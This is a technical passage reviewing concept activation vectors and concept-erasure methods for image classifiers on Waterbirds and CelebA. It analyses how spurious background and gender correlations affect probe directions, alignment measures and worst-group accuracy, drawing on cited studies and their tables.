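$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{land}}=1-\text{TCAV}_{\text{water}}-(\text{share of images with a derivative of zero})$$

The two class probabilities are complementary as well. The landbird probability is one minus the waterbird probability, so any step that raises one lowers the other. Suppose a step towards water raises the waterbird probability in 90 of 100 images and lowers it in the other 10. Over those 100 images, the full set of scores is:

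| Vector | Score for waterbird probability | Score for landbird probability |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Land | 0.10 | 0.90 |

All four bars in a chart of these scores would come from the single number 0.90, even though they would look like four findings that support each other. Testing both concepts for significance is redundant too, because if the "water" scores from repeated runs differ significantly from 0.5, the "land" scores from the same runs must differ by the same amount in the other direction.

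The calculation uses the same images in both columns. Kim and colleagues instead score each class on its own images, so the table has two independent numbers, one per column.

Nicolson and colleagues point out that if no non-linear step follows a layer, as can happen at the end of a network, the derivative of the raw class output is the same for every image, so the score of any single vector is exactly 0 or 1. They leave such layers out of their TCAV tests, including the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. Using probabilities instead of raw outputs doesn't help, because it changes the size of each derivative but not its sign. All four scores at such a layer therefore depend on one sign, whichever images the researcher uses.

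The scores for the two classes need not add up to one if the network has a separate raw output for each class and the researcher uses those outputs, as Kim and colleagues do. A direction for "there is a bird in the picture", for example, could raise both outputs. In a network with only two classes, however, the scores may still add up to nearly one. Cross-entropy training, the usual kind, changes the final weight vectors of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts at every step, so the sum of the vectors keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero under a penalty on large weights. If the learned weights are much larger than the starting ones, each output is nearly the negative of the other.

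The link between "water" and "land" no longer holds if the two vectors come from different sets of negative examples. It is also weaker when there are more concepts. Kim and colleagues trained a "striped" vector against pictures of dots and meshes, and vectors for the other two textures can be trained the same way. If each vector is a difference of means and each texture has the same number of pictures, the three vectors add up to zero. The output's derivatives along them then also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If none of the derivatives is zero, the three scores can add up to anything from 1 to 2.

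### Opposite images or random images as negatives

A "water" vector needs images without water for comparison. The researcher can use either images of the opposite concept, here land, or a random sample of images. Kim and colleagues describe both options, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* uses random samples throughout because they are often easier to obtain.

If the random sample comes from Waterbirds itself, the choice makes no difference to a mean-difference vector. The average over all images is a mixture of the two background averages, with water making up 26% of the training set, so

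$$\mu_{\text{water}}-\mu_{\text{all}}=0.74\,(\mu_{\text{water}}-\mu_{\text{land}})$$

The vector is shorter but has the same direction, and TCAV uses only the direction. The "land" vector is −0.26 times the same difference, so the cosine between the two vectors is still −1. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* includes an experiment of this kind on income data, in which the "male" and "female" vectors each use random examples from the training set as negatives. As the samples grow, the mean-difference versions of those two vectors must approach exactly opposite directions.

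Replacing the land images with random photographs from elsewhere does change the direction. Subtracting land images from water images cancels everything the two sets share, including the features of a bird pasted onto a scene. Random photographs mostly lack these features, so subtracting them leaves the features in the vector. The vector then also includes whatever separates outdoor scenes from the average photograph, much of which is also present in forest scenes.

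The choice of negative examples can make the vectors for two "opposite" concepts similar. Suppose lakes and forests share an "outdoors" signal that is as strong as the signal specific to each, and that all three signals are perpendicular. The "water" and "land" vectors would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each were computed against general photographs, and −1 if each were computed against the other's images.

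Nicolson and colleagues found something similar in a melanoma classifier. Their skin images had three labels for each medical feature, such as regular, irregular or absent. Vectors trained against random images separated the medical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy. Using images labelled "absent" as negatives raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but concepts with opposed meanings then often had the most similar vectors. For instance, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive cosine with only one other vector, the one for irregular vascular structures (0.11). The researchers suggest that the shared negative set caused this, and conclude that the vectors do not represent the intended concepts.

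A milder reading is that the vectors may correctly represent the presence of vascular structures without distinguishing regular structures from irregular ones. Both vectors come from comparing skin with vascular structures to skin without them, so they should share a component for "vascular structures present". To capture regularity, the researcher would need to compare regular with irregular structures directly.

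*ConEx* takes its negatives from all the other concepts on its list, so if the list has only two, the negatives come from the opposite concept. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a method that averages the positive images and uses no negatives, so that the vector doesn't depend on a random sample. The next table shows each option applied to the Waterbirds training images.

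| Negatives for "water" | Contents of the mean-difference vector | Cosine with a "land" vector made the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Land images | Water minus land, plus 0.84 of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds | −1 |
| Random Waterbirds images | The same, at 74% of the length | −1 |
| Random photographs from elsewhere | Water, outdoor scenery, birds (mostly waterbirds), traces of pasting | Depends on how much the two sets share |
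| None | All of these, plus anything active in most images | Never negative if the layer's activations are never negative |

None of these options removes the bird type from the vector. Using scenes without birds, such as the original photographs in Places, would remove it but would also test the network on pictures unlike those it trained on.

Random negatives also add noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often levels off as $N$ grows, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of an image's derivative when that derivative is close to zero. The paper recommends one large sample for a stable vector, but several runs with modest samples for a stable score.

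### What "not blond" and "waterbird" contain

A concept vector for "blond" also depends on which images count as "not blond". CelebA images without the blond label show people with black, brown or grey hair, bald people, and people whose hats cover their hair. The mean-difference vector subtracts the average of all these images, which weights each group by how often it occurs.

Imagine that each hair colour has its own perpendicular direction, and that the non-blond images are 50% black-haired, 40% brown-haired and 10% grey-haired. The "blond" vector is then

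$$\text{blond}-0.5\,\text{black}-0.4\,\text{brown}-0.1\,\text{grey}$$

A person with black hair scores −0.5 and a person with grey hair −0.1. Grey hair scores as blonder than black hair on this vector only because grey is rarer among the negatives. A bald person, with no hair-colour signal, scores 0, which is higher than both. Drawing equal numbers from the four CelebA groups removes the link with gender but leaves the proportions of hair colours within the non-blond groups unchanged.

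"Waterbird" has the same problem on the positive side. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains classifiers for worst-group accuracy, lists eleven kinds of seabird and six kinds of waterfowl in the class, which share no single shape or colour. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists 36 seabird species for a task based on the same grouping. Fifteen are gulls or terns, so an average over the list will lean towards pale birds with long wings. Three are land birds (a meadowlark, a wood pewee and a towhee), while the task's landbird class includes a kingfisher.

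In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) states the assumption that a concept's activations are similar enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning. This assumption is harder to satisfy for a class as varied as waterbirds. In his experiments, concept vectors generally had more influence on the output when the activations were more uniform. A network trained to recognise waterbirds may satisfy the assumption in its last layers, because it has to give a mallard and an albatross the same answer. The assumption is less likely to hold in an early layer, or in a network trained for another purpose.

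### No picture with neither background, or with both

The Waterbirds labels, as listed in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), don't cover pictures with both water and forest in the background, or with neither. A test on Waterbirds therefore can't distinguish a vector that detects water from one that detects the absence of forest, or from one that compares water with forest.

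| Background | Detector of water | Detector of no forest | Comparison of water with forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Yes | Yes | Water |
| Forest | No | No | Forest |
| City street | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Lake with a wooded shore | Yes | No | Undecided |

All three are perfectly accurate on lakes and forests, and they disagree only in the last two rows. Some of the lake photographs probably contain trees, but the dataset still labels them as water. A researcher could use the published Waterbirds scripts to paste the same birds onto streets and see where those images fall.

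The CelebA gender label has the same limitation, because each portrait is either "male" or "not male". Hair colour is slightly better, because bald people are a natural "neither" case and CelebA labels baldness separately, but the usual four groups count them as non-blond.

The missing cases also affect experiments that edit the images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of whether classifiers go on using a visual cue after its removal, replaces the background of each Waterbirds image with one from the opposite category. It describes this as removing the original background cue, but when the swap removes a lake, it also adds a forest. Suppose that, compared with a neutral background, a lake raises the waterbird output by 2 and a forest lowers it by 1. The swap then lowers the output by 3, and attributing all of this to the loss of the lake would overstate the lake's effect by half. The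 swap does have the advantage of keeping the picture similar to the training images, whereas a plain grey background would be unlike any of them.

### When a contrast is what the user wants

Contrast vectors are still valid. Kim and colleagues recommend them for related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose separate vectors are often far from perpendicular. They call the result a relative CAV, and an image's position along it indicates which of the two concepts the image is closer to. The Waterbirds shortcut is also a contrast, since the network only had to tell lakes and oceans from forests. A vector called "water rather than forest" therefore suits the question of what would happen if the forest behind a bird became a lake, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the network recognises water.

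Walker works only with contrasts between two concepts. To build a concept boundary vector, he takes pairs of activations, one from each concept, that lie close together across the boundary between them. He scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then finds the vector most similar to these differences on average. He compared boundary vectors with ordinary relative CAVs in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, a step along the boundary vector raised the output for the target digit more than a step along the relative CAV did, and suppressed the output for the other digit more strongly.

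With ten digits, those are two separate results. In a two-class network that outputs complementary probabilities, they would be one, because whatever raises the target lowers the other class by the same amount. Walker also checked whether a vector from concept 1 to 2 plus a vector from 2 to 3 resembles the vector from 1 to 3. Boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs. However, unscaled mean-difference vectors pass this test exactly in any network, since

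$$(\mu_2-\mu_1)+(\mu_3-\mu_2)=\mu_3-\mu_1$$

A boundary vector is close to an average of differences, so part of its success may come from the same arithmetic.

Walker did not test Waterbirds or CelebA. In the noise-free additive model, his method would have an advantage on Waterbirds. The nearest water image to a landbird on land is a landbird on water, at a squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for a waterbird on water. Every pair would therefore match on bird type, and the vector would point exactly along the true background direction, however strong the correlation between bird type and background. But with a noise variance of 0.1 in each of 100 dimensions, the squared distances from one image to the candidates have a standard deviation of about 2.4, and in 2,048 dimensions about 11. Noise would then largely determine which images form a pair, and since most water images show waterbirds,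 many landbirds would be paired with a waterbird.

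## Probe experiments: what a probe's accuracy says about its concept

The additive model starts from a known background direction. In a trained network that direction is unknown, so researchers usually judge a concept vector by its probe's accuracy on held-out images. Experiments on real networks show that a probe can be accurate even when its vector doesn't represent the concept. The same experiments include other tests, which need data in addition to concept labels, such as object outlines or pairs of images that differ in one part.

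### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for objects that never appeared in the probes' training images. They recorded activations near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took their concepts from Broden, an image collection with pixel-level outlines of objects, and kept the 148 objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area, including "building", "dog" and "car". For each concept, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 100 of each.

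At the network's usual input size, each image has about 100,000 activations at this layer. With so many dimensions and only 100 images, all 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, and countless other directions would have done the same. The held-out images narrow the choice, but the false-positive experiment suggests that they don't narrow it enough. For "horse", it works like this:

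1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives, now labelled "horse", from the 50 horse-free pictures in step 1.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, half of which contain horses.

The second probe's vector is a false-positive CAV. Over the 148 concepts, these probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had a mean cosine of 0.62, whereas the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations.

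That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers alone, because the first probe selected the second one's training images. Suppose the first probe had found the true concept direction $w$ and used nothing else. Noise would still push some images without the concept over the threshold, and these images would have only noise along $w$ in common. Given enough images, the mean difference between them and ordinary negatives would therefore also point along $w$. By my calculation, at a noise variance of 0.1 the first probe would be 94% accurate and the second 91%, with a cosine of 1 between them, even though neither would use a spurious feature.

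The content of the false positives is better evidence. They suggest that the "building" probe responds to sky and the "car" probe to roads and buildings. Sky isn't part of a building, and roads aren't part of a car, so these vectors are misaligned. For "dog", the false positives suggest that the probe responds to features of living animals, some of which arguably belong to the concept. The researchers also generated synthetic images that match each vector as closely as possible. The images for "car" contained vegetation and road, which became much fainter after the researchers subtracted the vector's component along the false-positive direction. If the two vectors also share part of the concept, this subtraction removes that part too.

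On Waterbirds, the group labels would make false positives easy to interpret. If a "water background" vector ignores the bird, waterbirds should make up 1.6% of its false positives on the training set, the same as their share of all land pictures there. For the mixed mean-difference vector in the additive model, again at a noise variance of 0.1, they would make up about 34%.

### Three measures of alignment

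Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures that don't rely on ordinary accuracy. One is hard accuracy, the probe's accuracy after they replace the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that lack the concept. A probe that recognises horses by their pasture should fail on these images. They took the idea from worst-group accuracy.

The segmentation score measures where in the image the probe's output comes from. At each position in the layer, they multiply the activations by the vector's weights, add up the results, and include an equal share of the probe's offset. The score is

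$$S=\frac{\text{positive contributions inside the object's outline}}{\text{all positive contributions}}$$

averaged over images. If the contributions were spread evenly, the score would equal the object's share of the image area.

Augmentation robustness tests whether the vector reacts to changes that leave the concept in place: flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise, or replacing its background. If $\Delta z$ is the resulting change in activations and $v$ has length 1, then

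$$R=1-\text{average of }\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\lVert\Delta z\rVert}$$

The experiments compared several kinds of probe. A segmentation probe learns to reproduce the object's outline position by position, and a mixed vector is the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors. Each kind also has a pooled version, which uses the same weights at every position in the image.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
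|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

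The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell 28 percentage points on images with new backgrounds, to only 5 points above chance. Part of that drop may have come from the cut-and-paste editing itself, since the network was not trained on such images and may process them oddly. This is less of a concern on Waterbirds, where networks are fine-tuned only on composites of this kind.

The segmentation probe has the best hard accuracy, but even its pooled version reaches only 60.7%. The probe also leads on the segmentation score, but this is less informative because it was trained on outlines. It also tends to pick up textures. For "car", it responded to shiny metal, while the classifier responded to wheels and road.

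Robustness is the hardest of the three to interpret. In 100,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.997, higher than every probe in the table. A high score therefore means little unless the vector also detects the concept, though a low score is still a warning.

Pooling improved nearly every entry, perhaps partly because it prevents a probe from relying on a particular place in the image. The unpooled "building" vectors often responded to the upper corners, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. A "water background" probe trained on lakes and forests could also come to rely on position, and this would be hard to detect from accuracy alone.

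The mean-difference vectors did worst on all three alignment measures, and their accuracy did not improve with more training images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one image without it hardly changes the mean, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to such exceptions.

The same paper also gives evidence that the vectors partly capture their concepts. ImageNet has 117 dog classes, and a vector for "dog" ought to raise the network's output for these more than for others. The researchers calculated TCAV scores for all 1,000 classes on pictures with dogs. The scores averaged about 70% for the dog breeds and were mostly close to 50% elsewhere, whichever kind of probe they used. A vector that represented only lawns and sofas would be unlikely to produce higher scores for dog breeds specifically. In several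 late layers, however, the scores were not clearly higher for the dog classes, even though linear probes generally become more accurate with depth. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore yield a worse vector.

### Comparing a vector with a known direction

A cosine with the true concept direction would measure alignment directly. Pahde and colleagues obtained such a direction by making pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and subtracting the activations:

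$$d_i=f_l(x_i^{+})-f_l(x_i^{-})$$

Their alignment score is the average cosine between a concept vector and these differences.

One of their datasets was based on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from parts. They created ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a certain beak or pair of wings, and chose the other parts at random for every image. To remove a concept, they chose the defining part again at random and kept the rest of the bird. They also used skin photographs with an added timestamp and X-rays of hands with increased brightness.

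In all three datasets, at each of the 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the mean-difference vector was closer to the true direction than the vector from a linear support vector machine. But the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so choosing a vector by how well it separated the images would have meant choosing the less aligned one.

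The better direction also improved some of the results that depend on it. In FunnyBirds, the network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues measured its distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Mean-difference vectors reached this maximum in all three networks they tested, while classifier vectors reached it only in ResNet-18. The distance ignores the sign, so a vector pointing the wrong way could also reach the maximum. In one VGG16 example, noise in the classifier vector for "wing" did make the measured influence negative.

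They also used the vectors to correct networks that relied on an added artefact, by continuing training with a penalty on the square of the derivative used in TCAV, taken along the artefact's vector. The benefit of a better vector depended heavily on the network. In VGG16, the timestamp at first accounted for 62% of the relevance that a pixel-attribution method assigned to the image. Correction with the mean-difference vector reduced this to 26%, compared with 54–60% for the four kinds of classifier vector. In ResNet-18, the timestamp's share fell only from 30% to 28% with the mean-difference vector, and to 29% with the classifier vectors.

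Pahde and colleagues' results favour the mean difference, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' results count against it. The datasets probably explain much of the disagreement, since the other parts in FunnyBirds are random, while objects in Broden's photographs are naturally correlated with their surroundings. Waterbirds is closer to Broden in this respect, so the good results on FunnyBirds are weak support for using mean-difference vectors on Waterbirds. A version of FunnyBirds in which a certain beak usually came with certain wings would allow a direct test.

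### When the experimenter sets the correlation

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements, their dataset of coloured, textured shapes, varying the correlation between being red and being a triangle. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

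The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the unaltered version, and a small one when only triangles could be red. When red and triangles always occurred together, the cosine was close to that of a concept with itself. The example images alone can explain this last result. If they follow the same rule, the images with red are exactly the images with triangles, so any method would produce the same vector for both, apart from random variation between runs.

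The version in which only triangles could be red had a clearer effect on TCAV. For the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape, TCAV scores were high for "red" as well as for "striped" and "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network probably didn't use red, since it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. They attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors.

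This argument has a gap, because red is a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle in that version, so a network could use it as extra evidence without making mistakes. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it does, because colour and shape would then point to different answers. Waterbirds and CelebA already contain images with this kind of conflict in their minority groups.

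Elements also revealed problems that have nothing to do with correlated concepts. A vector belongs to one layer, and Nicolson and colleagues asked whether vectors for the same concept in two layers can have the same effect on the network. If $g$ is the function from the earlier layer to the later one, this requires

$$g(a+v_1)=g(a)+v_2$$

for the activations $a$ of every image. They prove that it holds only if $g$ is a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly with every step of $v_1$, which is an unlikely property for a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to match the earlier layer's "striped" vector did not match it exactly.

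TCAV scores can depend on the layer. In one Elements network, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probe accuracy was above 93% at every layer. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues used a score that is 1 if the direction of influence is the same at all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively, but a result from a single layer can still be misleading.

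A concept's vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the "striped" vector had large weights on the left side of the layer and almost none on the right. Nicolson and colleagues check for this by computing the length of the vector's weights at each position. This check would be useful for background vectors on Waterbirds, because the bird covers part of every scene and the probe may rely on the areas that are visible most often.

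### Whether concepts appear where they should

A concept such as "grey leg" appears in a specific part of the picture, so researchers can check whether its CAV responds there. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) did this for a post-hoc concept bottleneck model in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The post-hoc kind is built on an already trained network and computes each score with a CAV. Their model scored 112 concepts on CUB, the bird collection from which Waterbirds takes its birds.

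First they checked CUB's labels to see whether the concepts that mattered most to a prediction were present in the image. They ranked each concept by its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The top concept was present in only 49% of all test images, and in 55% of the test images that the model classified correctly.

However, this product can be large even when the vectors work properly. If a bird has no white throat, its "white throat" score may be negative, and a negative weight for the predicted class then makes the product positive. Lacking a white throat can be a good reason to choose that class. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84% of images. Much of the apparent failure may therefore come from how the classifier combined the scores.

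This objection applies less to their location test. They weighted the network's last feature maps by each CAV to make a heatmap, then checked whether the heatmap's most active region contained the centre of the relevant body part. CUB provides these centres for 12 parts, which they could match to 89 of the concepts.

| Share of the image in the active region | Share of top concepts whose part centre falls inside |
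|---|---|
| 1/12 (8%) | 13.3% |
| 1/4 (25%) | 33.4% |
| 1/2 (50%) | 59.0% |

The larger a region is, the more likely it is to contain the centre even when placed at random, and measured against that baseline the vectors did only slightly better than chance. In one example, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole bird.

Such a test is difficult in a deep layer, since each position can receive information from most of the image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a network whose features each depend on a small image patch. Each feature's location was then exact, but the model still didn't always detect concepts in the right place. When trained with one set of concept labels per species, it used the head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail. If every bird of a species has the same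 labels, a distinctive head is enough to predict them all. Waterbirds has the same weakness, since a bird's head, legs and outline could all help a probe predict the background label.

They also covered body parts and measured whether the concept scores changed. In a more flexible type of bottleneck model, the scores hardly changed. Saralajew and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that similarly found that covering either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Covering a part gives stronger evidence than a heatmap because it changes the input and doesn't assume that information stays in one place inside the network.

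*Inference Dynamics* gives a reason to be cautious about that assumption. It compares an image's activations with those of the same image without a certain cue, such as its original background. Deeper in the network, the differences spread beyond the cue's original position. A late-layer vector for "water background" might therefore be well aligned even if its heatmap highlights the bird.

### What group labels can and cannot show

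The tests described so far need outlines, part positions or specially made images. Waterbirds and CelebA come with group labels, which answer a narrower question: does the vector's score change with the correlated property when the intended one stays the same? For a "water background" vector, a researcher can compute two numbers from the average scores of the four groups:

- The background effect is the average score on water minus the average score on land, with the two bird types weighted equally.
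- The bird effect is the average score of waterbirds minus that of landbirds, with the two backgrounds weighted equally.

In the additive model with perpendicular directions, the ratio of the bird effect to the background effect is 0 for a perfect background vector and 0.84 for the mean-difference vector from the training set. Unlike accuracy, this ratio doesn't depend on the probe's threshold.

The ratio can also be high for a perfect vector if the network represents water and waterbirds in overlapping directions. For example, if $u$ and $w$ had a cosine of 0.5, the true background direction would show a bird effect half as large as its background effect. Pairs of images that differ only in background would distinguish this case from a flawed vector, because a perfect vector would still match the change in activations between them.

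| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by group | Whether the labelled correlate affects the vector | Influence of unlabelled properties | Available | Available, but only 180 blond men in the test set |
| Object outlines | Which parts of the image contribute | Which feature is responsible, especially in late layers | Bird outlines from CUB | Of little use for gender, whose cues are spread over the face |
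| Image pairs | How activations change with the concept | Whether the change introduced other differences | Same bird on two backgrounds | Requires edited faces |
| Data with known rules | Whether an importance score is correct | Whether photographs give the same result | Requires a new dataset | Requires a new dataset |

On Waterbirds, the group labels can also be used to estimate the true direction, because birds and backgrounds are paired at random within each class. For each bird type, a researcher can subtract the mean activation of the test images with land backgrounds from the mean activation of those with water backgrounds, then average the two differences. In the additive model, with a noise variance of 0.1 in all 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's final layer, this estimate would have a cosine of about 0.91 with $w$. The same method is riskier on CelebA because the two properties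 were not paired at random.

No published study appears to have used the CUB bird masks to check concept vectors on Waterbirds, although several have done similar work. *Inference Dynamics* uses the masks to study how deep in the network a cue's influence can still be reversed. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes a segmentation model trained on the CUB masks to separate birds from backgrounds, and uses Waterbirds to test classifiers.

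*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test of a concept-based classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds images, using masks from the method's own preprocessing to separate foreground from background. With only the foreground visible, the classifier's average accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 84.7% for the full input, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With only the background visible, its accuracy was above 90% on two of the groups and only about a third on the other two, as one would expect if it classified birds by their background. The test measures how accurate the classifier is with each part of the image, but it doesn't test whether any single concept vector represents the background.

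The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with the published Waterbirds scripts. A researcher could paste each test bird onto both a lake and a forest, subtract one set of activations from the other, and compare the average difference with vectors learned from the skewed training set. Using several lakes and forests per bird would limit the effect of any one scene on the result.

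## Removal experiments: deleting a background or gender direction

Comparing a concept vector with the true direction requires new images, such as the same bird on a lake and in a forest. A removal experiment needs only the group labels that Waterbirds and CelebA already have. The researcher deletes the "background" or "gender" vector from the activations and checks whether the classifier does better on the minority groups. An improvement may mean that the vector captured the intended concept, but worst-group accuracy can also rise for other reasons. In one set of CelebA experiments, it rose after the deletion of vectors that mixed gender with hair colour.

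### How a removal experiment works

1. Train a network on the correlated data and freeze it up to some layer, usually the last one before the output.
2. Use labelled activations at that layer to learn one or more directions for the correlate.
3. Delete those directions from the activations of every image.
4. Either keep the rest of the network as it was or refit it on the changed activations.
5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

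If the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and form the columns of a matrix $V$, the deletion is

$$z'=z-VV^\top z$$

With a single direction, this is the projection from the additive model.

Step 4 matters because, if the last layer is left unchanged, setting a component to zero can shift the outputs of all images by a similar amount, much like moving the decision threshold. Errors then move from one class to the other, so worst-group accuracy can change even if the vector is meaningless. P-ClArC, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, reduces this problem by setting the component to its average over images without the unwanted property, so the outputs for those images barely change. Refitting the last layer solves the problem, since a new offset absorbs the shift, but it also gives the classifier a second round of training, which may account for any improvement.

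### How each method chooses what to delete

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Kumar and colleagues analysed, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes its direction. Holstege and colleagues stopped it when a t-test could no longer distinguish the classifier from one that always guesses the more common background. On correlated data, the bird still helps predict the background after the background signal is gone, so INLP continues too long and starts deleting information about the bird. In Holstege and colleagues' synthetic data, INLP got worse with more examples, probably because the test could then detect the bird's predictive value more easily.

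Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) trains a projection against a classifier. The classifier learns to predict the background from the projected activations, and the projection changes until the classifier fails. Holstege and colleagues stopped when the classifier's accuracy fell below 51%, which required removing only one direction in every case. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses an exact formula for a transformation that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept label.

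INLP, RLACE and LEACE use only the background labels. By their own standard, a complete removal includes whatever the bird reveals about the background.

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), which Holstege and colleagues introduced, uses the bird labels too. It fits the two perpendicular classifiers described earlier and then proceeds in two loops. The inner loop deletes the bird direction and refits both classifiers until it finds no further bird direction. The outer loop then deletes the background direction that is left and starts again. A direction counts as background only if it passes two tests:

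- It predicts the background better than a constant guess does.
- It predicts the background better than it predicts the bird.

Both tests weight the four groups equally, including the rare ones. With an ordinary average, JSE did worse on Waterbirds at high correlations.

The bird labels give JSE an advantage, but INLP and RLACE could use them too if a researcher ran them on images with equal numbers from each group, or on landbirds alone. Holstege and colleagues balanced the training batches for INLP and RLACE by background but not by group, so their comparison doesn't show how much of JSE's lead comes from the joint fit and how much from the extra labels.

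### Accuracy at different strengths of correlation

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of each dataset with different correlations, reduced its 2,048 final-layer activations to 300 dimensions, and averaged the results of five runs. In the 90% version of Waterbirds, nine in ten pictures with a water background show waterbirds, and nine in ten of those with a land background show landbirds. In the 90% version of CelebA, nine in ten women are blond and nine in ten men are not. The 50% versions and the test sets have no such correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

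| Method | Waterbirds, 50% | Waterbirds, 70% | Waterbirds, 90% | CelebA, 50% | CelebA, 70% | CelebA, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3 | 83.6 | 72.4 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| INLP | 87.4 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| RLACE | 87.5 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| LEACE | 87.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 74.4 |

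Deleting a background or gender direction does little harm when that attribute isn't correlated with the label. But in the 90% version of Waterbirds, JSE is the only method in the table that improves on leaving the activations unchanged, and RLACE lowers worst-group accuracy by 15 percentage points.

In the 90% version of CelebA, INLP, RLACE and LEACE all raise worst-group accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but they do so by improving accuracy on some groups and reducing it on others. RLACE raises accuracy on blond men from 55% to 88% and lowers it on blond women from 96% to 60%. Blond women and non-blond men then replace blond men as the worst groups.

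The next table shows this reversal, calculated for this report from the published group accuracies in the 90% versions. The Waterbirds column gives how many percentage points more often the classifier predicts "waterbird" on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds, averaged over the two bird types. The CelebA column gives how many percentage points more often it predicts "blond" for women than for men, averaged over the two hair labels.

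| Method | Effect of water on "waterbird" | Effect of being a woman on "blond" |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | +20.0 | +33.7 |
| Adversarial removal | +21.7 | +32.7 |
| INLP | −15.5 | −28.0 |
| RLACE | −28.1 | −29.3 |
| LEACE | −23.4 | −24.2 |
| JSE | +0.7 | +13.5 |

After deletion with INLP, RLACE or LEACE, a water background makes the classifier less likely to answer "waterbird", reversing the original shortcut. The additive model predicts this reversal for a mixed vector, and Holstege and colleagues also attribute it to mixed features.

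JSE nearly eliminates the background effect in Waterbirds but leaves a gender effect of 13.5 points in CelebA. Part of this gender effect may not come from the learned correlation, since even a standard classifier trained on the 50% version shows an effect of 6.5 points.

Adversarial removal retrains the whole network so that a probe can no longer detect the background. The probe's accuracy fell below 55%, which researchers commonly accept as successful removal, but the classifier relied on the background as much as before.

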